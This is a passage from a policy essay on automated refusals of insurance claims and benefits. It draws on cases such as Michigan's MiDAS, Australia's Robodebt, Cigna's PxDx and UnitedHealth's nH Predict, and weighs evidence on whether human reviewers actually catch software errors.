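Requiring a person to approve each refusal makes refusals more expensive. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that automation makes it cheaper for a government to use its powers, and that human involvement adds friction. The same applies to an insurer. Suppose it pays $50 for each review, and its reviewers confirm all of the software's refusals. Refusing a $1,000 scan still saves $950, but refusing a $60 blood test saves only $10, so the insurer has little reason to refuse blood tests in bulk. For expensive care, the rule restrains the insurer only if reviewers reject some of the software's refusals.

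Government agencies can gain from refusals too. Huq notes that they may have financial reasons to leave flawed records uncorrected. If a record wrongly shows that an applicant owns a second home, the agency saves money until somebody fixes it.

The argument reverses when an institution gains by approving. Suppose a mortgage company earns a $4,000 fee on every loan and sells the loan to investors within a month. If the borrower defaults two years later, the investors lose money and she may lose her house, but the company keeps its fee. An approve-only rule doesn't protect her, and it gives the company another small reason to approve, because a refusal would require a $50 review.

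| Institution | What it gains from | Decision to reserve for people |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer that collects a fixed premium | Refusing | Refusal |
| Benefit agency with a tight budget | Refusing | Refusal |
| Lender that keeps its loans | Judging borrowers correctly | Neither |
| Lender that earns a fee and sells its loans | Approving | Approval |
| Visa office that charges everyone the same fee | Neither | Neither |

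Requiring a person to approve risky mortgages would not help much if that person earned a commission on each one. The same concern applies to refusals, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where contractors earn a share of the savings. For mortgages, Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis by requiring a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower could repay, rather than human approval. A lender may use software to make that determination, but the lender is liable if it ignores the evidence.

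The incentive argument explains the American insurance laws well but Canada's visitor visas poorly. The immigration department makes no money by refusing Mei, although officials may fear blame for admitting the wrong person. The argument gives only modest support to the European rule on platform work. A platform that suspends an honest driver loses a worker, but if hundreds of others are waiting to drive, that loss may be too small to make the platform careful.

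### Who should bear the risk of a mistake

Criminal courts would rather free a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one. American procedure has something like an approve-only rule, because a judge may acquit a defendant when the evidence is too weak but may not order a jury to convict.

In the earlier model, let *D* be the harm of a wrongful refusal and *F* the harm of a wrongful grant. If an agency must either grant or refuse, refusing does less expected harm when the applicant's chance of qualifying is below *F* / (*D* + *F*). If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, the agency should refuse only applicants with less than about a 9 percent chance of qualifying.

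This argument is about how strong the evidence for a refusal must be. Software can apply a 9 percent threshold as easily as a person, so a supporter of approve-only rules also has to show that people are better at recognizing the doubtful cases.

Another weakness of the comparison with criminal law is that a wrongful grant can take something from another applicant, while a wrongful acquittal doesn't send another defendant to prison. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only because a conscientious employee looked into the result. If a housing authority with 100 vouchers and a long waiting list gives 10 vouchers to people who don't qualify, 10 families who do qualify go without. Each wrongful grant then does about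 as much harm as a wrongful refusal, so the threshold rises from 9 to 50 percent.

Health insurance is different because an insurer can usually pay for one more scan. If it has 100,000 members and pays for an unnecessary $1,000 scan, each member loses one cent. A patient who wrongly goes without a scan might suffer $20,000 of harm. The preference for wrongful grants therefore carries over to insurance fairly well, as long as they don't become so common that premiums rise sharply. It carries over badly to housing vouchers and other funds that run out.

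Courts don't always extend the preference to benefits either. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) compares how eleven legal systems would handle hypothetical cases. In one, an algorithm flags a woman on unemployment benefits as a possible fraudster, and the agency tells her to prove that she is unemployed or repay the money. In Germany, she would bear the burden of proof in the repayment dispute, but the prosecution would bear it if the state charged her with fraud.

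### Michigan and Robodebt

Two benefit systems show what can happen when an agency makes people disprove a computer-generated accusation. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. The agency often sent its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and it treated a failure to reply as a reason to find fraud. It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

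In 2017 the agency reviewed its findings. It had been wrong in about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 cases that software decided alone, and in about 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 cases in which staff were involved. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the figures don't prove that their involvement halved the error rate. But 44 percent is still a very high error rate, which suggests that involving a person was not enough. The agency had stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in 2015, and legislators later reduced the penalties. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

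Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simpler method. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared those averages with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the second half. The calculation assigned her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. She then had to find old payslips to show that her reports were correct.

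In late 2019 the Australian government stopped basing debts on averaged income alone. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a law under which agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

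If an approve-only rule had covered demands for repayment, an official would have had to decide on every Robodebt claim. Officials who followed instructions to average people's income would have reached the same wrong answers, but much more slowly. Before automation, the government sent about 20,000 letters a year about possible overpayments, and afterwards it sent about 20,000 a week. The friction Huq describes would have limited the damage even if no official had noticed the mistake. A rule requiring evidence of what people earned each fortnight would have prevented most of that damage.

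### Somebody who can explain

In 2016, Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and let an algorithm decide instead. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), the algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help using the toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors that the residents' lawyers found.

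The amputee could easily have rebutted the reason for the cut if somebody had told him what it was. The best argument for treating refusals differently when it comes to explanations is that a refused person needs reasons to find a mistake, while someone who gets everything she asked for rarely does. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reflects this difference by guaranteeing a hearing before an individual decision only if the decision would affect the person adversely.

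De Bellis also considers a tax bill and a penalty for fraud that an authority justifies only by pointing to its algorithm. Courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would annul both because the authority gave no proper reasons. German courts could annul the tax bill for lack of evidence. Chinese law forbids agencies to base unfavorable decisions solely on technology without human oversight, which is close to an approve-only rule.

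But a duty to give reasons doesn't by itself require a person to make the decision. In France, people can ask an agency which criteria its algorithm used and how it weighted them, and a program could produce that answer. An agency can also be responsible for a decision that no person made. According to Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), Spanish law attributes automated decisions to the public authority even when no official took part. Austria requires an authorized official to approve and sign written decisions, though she calls the signature "merely formal". Italy's 2025 law on AI makes a person solely responsible for any decision that involves AI, whether favorable or not.

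Human control can also make adverse decisions worse. Ferrari Zumbini describes how officials in the Chinese province of Henan manipulated a pandemic tracking system in 2022. Because hundreds of people were planning to protest over a financial scandal, the officials gave them a red code, which marked them as a health risk and stopped them from traveling. The system would presumably have let them travel if officials had not interfered.

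### Huq's alternative

Huq considers a right to human review that covers only refusals and rejects it for three reasons. People who don't qualify will ask for reviews too, and some will persuade the reviewer. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, an applicant's other reasons can't change the result. And if the software is missing a relevant fact, fixing it for everyone is better than correcting one case at a time.

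His first objection is that wealth or education will determine who asks for a review. This objection is weaker against an approve-only rule than against the right he had in mind, because the rule has a person look at every proposed refusal. Reviewers can still make the results worse. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, and in some places they almost doubled. Several studies found that probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate when they overrode a risk score. But a physician who reads Ana's records may have better information than an officer predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

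The objection about fixed facts is convincing for refusals based on facts such as expired coverage, which most state insurance laws already leave to software. The argument for repairing the software is also sound, but somebody has to discover the faults first. If physicians keep overturning the same kind of proposed refusal, the insurer learns where its software fails. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in this way.

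Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do. The software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves the requirements on privacy, equality and due process for later work. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses 8 percent of qualified patients with knee pain, when comparable software refuses 1 percent. Under Huq's proposal, Ana could challenge the software itself, and a successful challenge would help every patient like her. The right would also cover wrongful grants, which an approve-only rule doesn't address.

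The proposal offers less to a patient whose insurer has good software. Huq argues that a mistake is not by itself a legal or moral wrong, just as courts accept that some convictions will be mistaken. If Ana is one of the 1 percent, she may have no claim, although a physician might have noticed the problem in five minutes. She would also need figures on wrongful refusals, which insurers rarely have for patients who never appeal. Audits and individual reviews work better together, because audits can find faults that affect many people while reviews can find unusual cases.

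In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) argues that generative AI has made human decision-makers more important. Software can now write plausible reasons for almost any result, so a well-written letter no longer shows that anybody thought about the case. He relies partly on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The court held that the minister had to consider people's representations himself and could not rely on a summary.

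Pasquale would let software decide simple, low-stakes cases, as long as people can appeal to a person. His examples are a ticket for driving through a red light and a license for sport fishing. The ticket is a penalty and the license is a grant, so he distinguishes simple from difficult decisions more than favorable from unfavorable ones. Still, his argument is stronger for refusals, because if Ana's insurer approves her scan, there is no losing side whose arguments somebody should have considered.

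### How people react to a machine's decision

Some people defend approve-only rules by arguing that a machine's refusal offends an applicant's dignity. If they mean that applicants feel worse when a machine refuses them than when a person does, experiments can test the claim, and so far they give it little support.

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of favorable and unfavorable decisions. People reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, but the difference was smaller when they were rejected. The paper's explanation is that people like to take credit for success, which is easier when another person has chosen them. When they fail, they find it about as easy to blame an algorithm as a person.

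The studies covered loan and membership applications, among others (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). Telling people that an employee oversaw the algorithm did not remove the difference, but giving the algorithm a human name or face made people more positive. Companies that designed their procedures around these results would have people deliver the good news, the opposite of an approve-only system.

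Chao and Choi (2026) found a difference between human and AI decisions when the outcome was unfavorable, where Yalcin and colleagues had found less of one. Participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their project, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They thought a favorable decision was fair whoever made it, but an unfavorable one seemed fairer when it came from AI. The full paper, *For me or against me?*, reports six experiments with 2,794 people and attributes the result to a belief that AI is unemotional. Chao and Choi measured how fair the decision seemed, while Yalcin and colleagues measured what people thought of the company, and people can find a decision fair and still think less of the company that made it.

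A human refusal may also hurt for longer. *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (Universität Bielefeld, 2026) describes a study of online job applications in which people felt about equally bad at first whether a person or an algorithm had rejected them. But those rejected by a person brooded and blamed themselves more, by about half a standard deviation on each measure. They tended to conclude that they were worse than the other candidates, while people rejected by an algorithm more often attributed the rejection to a poor match.

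Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested real but low-stakes decisions. They told 329 German students that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their course topics, though the process was the same in both cases. Students who liked their topic thought the process was fairer, and it made no difference who they believed had decided.

People who depend on benefits may feel differently. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 Americans about AI decisions on welfare. People answering for themselves would, on average, give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to get a decision a week sooner. Those who received welfare were more reluctant to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to use the views of students or office workers as a substitute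 for those of claimants.

Dignity may also be about how an institution ought to treat people, regardless of how they feel. But Huq points out that dignity can also favor machines. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, perhaps hurriedly or with obvious dislike. An approve-only system spares the people it approves from that experience, while those whose cases are in doubt still face it.

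A better argument for human refusals, based on the experiments, is that people may be too willing to accept a refusal from a machine. Chao and Choi found that participants were far less inclined to question or appeal an unfavorable decision when AI had made it. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates, appeals reverse about 93 of every 1,000 refusals. If patients appealed a third less often because software had refused them, and won at the same rate, about 31 of those 93 refusals would stand. Nobody has measured the effect on real patients, so it could be much smaller.

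When Chao and Choi reminded participants that AI can reproduce human biases, the difference disappeared. A plain warning in the refusal letter might therefore lead more people to appeal, and it may be a cheaper remedy than human review.

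## Do the people who sign refusals really decide them?

A law can require a physician to sign any refusal of Ana's scan, but the signature doesn't prove the physician thought about her knee. If reviewers confirm every refusal the software proposes, the software is in effect making the decisions. Lawsuits accuse two of the largest American insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, of working this way, though both companies say doctors made the decisions.

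### Cigna's batches

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary, and one of its medical directors signed the refusal letter. ProPublica reported in 2023 that she had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

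The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. Cigna pays a bill automatically if it matches the list, and a medical director has to sign the refusal if it doesn't. Formally, the system can only approve, but former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

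Company records showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, the same refusals would have taken about 25,000 hours.

Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to question it. PxDx made refusing cheaper. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per refusal, probably less than a full review would have cost. At $150 an hour, a doctor's 1.2-second signature costs five cents. Cigna had kept the human signature but removed most of the friction that Huq values in human decisions.

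Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Its lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a refusal.

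Even by Cigna's account, the doctors mostly looked at the same facts the software had already compared. They could catch a fault in the list, but they would usually miss a patient whose reason for needing the test was only in his medical records. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it on grounds of cost, saying that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He added that patients could still appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would.

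Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An independent reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still gave a bad reason, so a rule requiring reviewers to open the file will not prevent every mistake.

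### What the judge made of a button

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes most of the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its directors did so when they signed the refusals, but the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

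The patients also relied on California's older rule for staff, which says that no "individual" except a qualified clinician may refuse care as unnecessary. The judge accepted that letting PxDx refuse claims would break this rule, but didn't discuss whether a program is an individual. Californians may therefore have had some protection against automatic refusals before SB 1120. The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

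Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx refusals always come with a particular letter and that these patients' claims had none. The three suspected that Cigna had concealed its use of the system but had no evidence, and patients can hardly challenge a nominal review if only the insurer knows how it happened.

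Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set a trial for November 2027. Neither that court nor the one hearing a similar case in Connecticut had yet decided whether Cigna's doctors exercised any judgment of their own.

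The federal case over bulk denials mentioned earlier raised the same issue, though it involved no sophisticated software. In 2023, the Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers employers' health plans. It alleged that for about three years UMR had refused claims for urine drug tests as medically unnecessary without considering whether each patient needed one. It also accused UMR of refusing emergency room claims on the basis of diagnosis codes. UMR settled, so the court did not decide how much thought a refusal requires.

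### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

The UnitedHealth lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that the company's subsidiary naviHealth uses for Medicare Advantage patients recovering in skilled nursing facilities. The tool compares a patient with records of earlier patients to predict, among other things, how long she will need to stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a care support tool that helps patients and staff plan, and denies that it makes coverage decisions.

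UnitedHealth describes an almost textbook approve-only system, with nurses and therapists in place of software. It says its roughly 2,000 "care coordinators" may approve a stay but not refuse one. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review the patient's clinical information individually.

The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had pressed naviHealth's employees to keep patients' stays close to the tool's predictions, at first within 3 percent of the predicted number of days and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. The lawsuit alleges that employees who departed from the predictions risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool in place of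 doctors' judgment.

If the alleged pressure existed, it could have increased refusals even if every medical director was careful and none saw or followed the prediction. Coordinators trying to meet a target could have approved fewer long stays and referred more patients to the doctors, with much the same effect as raising EviCore's cutoff. Someone who investigated only the doctors who sign refusals would miss this.

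*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the 2022 rate was nine times the 2019 rate.

These figures are a good reason to investigate naviHealth, but they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. They cover requests to begin care, but a predicted discharge date matters most when a patient wants to stay longer. The overall rates also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth says under oath that it doesn't use the tool. The increase for skilled nursing is stronger evidence because naviHealth does use nH Predict there, but UnitedHealth had also changed who reviewed the requests. The pandemic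 also disrupted admissions in the same years.

### What is left of the UnitedHealth case

The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued in November 2023 along with other patients or their families. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The case drew new attention in September 2026, when social media posts presented it as breaking news about an AI with a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026) corrected the date in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

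The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed (Zachary 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). Even if that is true, the figure covers only the denials that patients appealed and doesn't measure how often the tool's predictions were wrong.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Its coverage documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, patients are relying on the insurer's own promise. An insurer could avoid this kind of lawsuit by promising less, which is a good reason to put the requirement in a statute.

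In March, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over documents from its internal AI review board, along with evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. These documents should reveal more about pressure on staff than about the accuracy of the predictions.

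The central allegation in the case, that software replaced doctors, remains unproven. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover other patients. By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense that would limit courts' power to recalculate premiums set through a regulatory process. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients objected that the company had known for months that they wanted to recover part of their premiums.

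### Can reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Legal cases show how a review can become a formality, but experiments are better for measuring how often people correct bad advice. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on insurance reviewers, so the evidence has to come from other work.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. He also argued that the policies make faulty software look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

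Some experiments are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three studies, none of which found that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. Participants in the Netherlands made imagined decisions about teachers' contracts. The first two studies had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

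This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but it doesn't show that reviewers think for themselves. A medical director who would sign anything a trusted colleague recommended could behave the same way. In the second study, people also followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an expert or an algorithm. The civil servants did not, possibly because a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families had recently made them more alert.

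Experiments with deliberately wrong advice come closer to what an insurance reviewer faces. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of images correctly, and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, the inexperienced classified only about 20 percent correctly, and even the most experienced only about 46 percent.

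Training in AI may not be enough to keep people from following its mistakes. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases. Those who got sound advice from a chatbot averaged 84.9 percent, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases averaged 73.3 percent.

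The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw hiring and lending recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reported that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. That matters for approve-only rules because a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can't easily notice that the software refers too many people from one group.

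Real workers do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Besides the scores, they had the caller's account and the family's records, while Cigna's doctors, according to former employees, had no second source of information.

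People can also trust software too little, as participants did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Whether people trust it too much or too little, the problem is telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who ignored all the software's advice would be no more useful than one who always followed it, unless her own judgment were better than the software's.

Human review can still be worthwhile despite these results. If insurance reviewers caught wrong refusals as often as the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, they would catch far more than the one in eight needed to justify review in the earlier example with a $20,000 harm. But the radiologists had the images in front of them and knew they were in a study, whereas a reviewer who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds will catch almost no wrong ones.

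### Six ways to make the review real

Legislators and insurers could try to make reviewers more independent, or check whether they already are. The table lists six remedies and where a rule or practice already includes them.

| Remedy | Existing rule or practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the software's output | Canada's immigration department does this | The referral itself is a hint |
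| Minimum time or a log of records opened | None of the eight state laws compared earlier appears to require either | An open file can go unread |
| Named reviewer | California, in refusal notices to doctors | A name can appear on thousands of refusals |
| Pay not linked to refusals | Federal rules for Medicaid managed care and most private health plans | Targets for speed can have the same effect |
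| Planted test cases | No state law compared earlier appears to require them | The cases must look real |
| Published overturn rates | Federal rules for Medicare Advantage and some other coverage | Few patients appeal |

Some experimental evidence supports hiding the software's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier substitutes for meal ingredients with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They disliked the designs that helped most, and reviewers paid by volume probably would too.

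However, people who decide first may become attached to their answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The study had only 19 participants, so this is weak evidence. For refusals, the drawback may be acceptable, because if a physician decides that Ana needs the scan and the software disagrees, the insurer can ask a second physician instead of expecting the first to give way.

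A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but reviewers can easily evade it. If Cigna's doctors had to spend two minutes on each claim, 300,000 refusals would take 10,000 hours instead of 100. At $150 an hour, each refusal would cost $5, which would discourage refusals of very cheap tests but hardly affect refusals of the nerve test. The doctors might also wait two minutes without reading anything. A log of which records a reviewer opened is more informative. It can't prove that she read them, but it could show that she refused 60,000 claims without opening any records.

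Naming the reviewer should help if she expects someone to ask her about the case. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other things did not help in the same way. The letter van Terheyden received named a doctor, but she had little reason to expect him to call. California's requirement of a direct telephone number is better if someone answers the calls.

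Federal rules already forbid Medicaid managed care companies from paying reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny necessary care. Most private health plans are barred from basing hiring, pay or promotion on how likely a reviewer is to support refusals. But a company can create pressure without mentioning refusals. ProPublica described monthly scorecards that showed Cigna's doctors how many PxDx cases they had handled, and former Cigna doctors said those figures counted only denials. UnitedHealth allegedly set a target that rewarded employees for staying close to a prediction, which managers could defend as a measure of accuracy. A stronger rule would cover targets for speed, referrals and length of stay, and protect coordinators as well as doctors.

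Planted test cases are the most direct measure of whether reviewers disagree with the software when they should. An insurer could take old refusals that an independent reviewer overturned, remove identifying details, and mix ten of them into a reviewer's ordinary pile. A reviewer who normally catches half of the wrong refusals would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of confirming all ten planted cases, while one who signs everything would always confirm them. Ten cases are therefore enough to expose a reviewer who signs everything, though estimating a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100.

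Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Airports already insert fake weapons into some X-ray images. If 10 of a reviewer's 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, adding 50 wrong ones as test cases raises the share of wrong refusals from 1 percent to almost 6 percent and adds only 5 percent to the reviewer's work.

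Published overturn rates are useful for comparing insurers, but they depend on appeals. The share of referred cases that reviewers approve might be a better figure, since it would be close to zero for reviewers who sign every refusal. But it can also mislead. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, reviewers approved 53 percent of referred cases on the relaxed setting, 60 percent on the original one and 70 percent on the strict one. The strict setting led to the most refusals, yet its reviewers would look the most independent. Regulators would need to publish the share of requests referred to reviewers as well as the share of those that reviewers approved.

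Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the kind of human oversight it plans works, and let the public examine the evidence. For an insurer, this could mean giving its reviewers planted cases before the software goes into use, under their normal workload and with the same information on the screen. If they confirmed nearly every wrong refusal, the insurer would have to change the review or do without the software's recommendations.

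## How can a request fail without a formal refusal, and how do applicants adapt?

A careful reviewer can protect only the patients whose requests reach her. If an insurer never answers a doctor's request for a scan, or returns it because a billing number is missing, the patient goes without the scan even though nobody has refused it. An insurer can also approve part of a request, pay for a cheaper service than the doctor billed, or take back the payment later. Doctors adapt by learning what reviewers look for and writing their requests to match.

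In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a clinician must review every refusal, yet many patients waited weeks for an answer in the first months.

### How the pilot works

WISeR covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Each state has one technology company that reviews the requests. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lets the company approve a request, approve part of it, refuse it, or dismiss it. Dismissals are for problems such as an invalid Medicare number or a request sent to the wrong company, and nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical necessity.

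A doctor may skip this step and treat the patient first. Medicare then holds the bill while the company asks for medical records. If the doctor doesn't send them within 45 days, Medicare refuses to pay, apparently without any clinician considering whether the patient needed the treatment.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to another clinician. But a formal appeal is possible only after she has treated the patient, billed Medicare and had the bill refused. Patients whose doctors won't take that risk never get to appeal, so appeal figures don't include them.

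For each refusal that stands, the company earns 25 percent of what Medicare usually spends on that service in the area, after a deduction for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If the usual spending is $1,000 and the deduction is 10 percent, the company earns $225. It earns nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and succeeds, or wins a later appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a safeguard, since the company must also pay to review every resubmission. That discourages wrongful refusals when doctors persist. But if 100 doctors receive wrongful refusals and 40 give up, the company earns $9,000 from those 40 cases. CMS also audits decisions and lowers payments for poor accuracy or slow answers. However, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, low quality scores reduce payments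 by only 5 to 10 percent. In this example, that is at most $23 per refusal.

The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company for Washington State, refused more than it approved. Figures from Texas are harder to interpret. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62 percent of requests there received initial approval, rising to 84 percent after a physician's review. If the software approved 62 of every 100 requests and physicians then approved 22 of the other 38, the system was an ordinary approve-only one. If the 38 were refusals that doctors had to contest, the reviewing physicians reversed more than half of them.

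### Weeks without an answer

CMS expects the companies to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned that the company had sent no decision letters.

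The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office says that in Washington State, the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when it delays treatment, but CMS's own letters make the reports of long delays credible.

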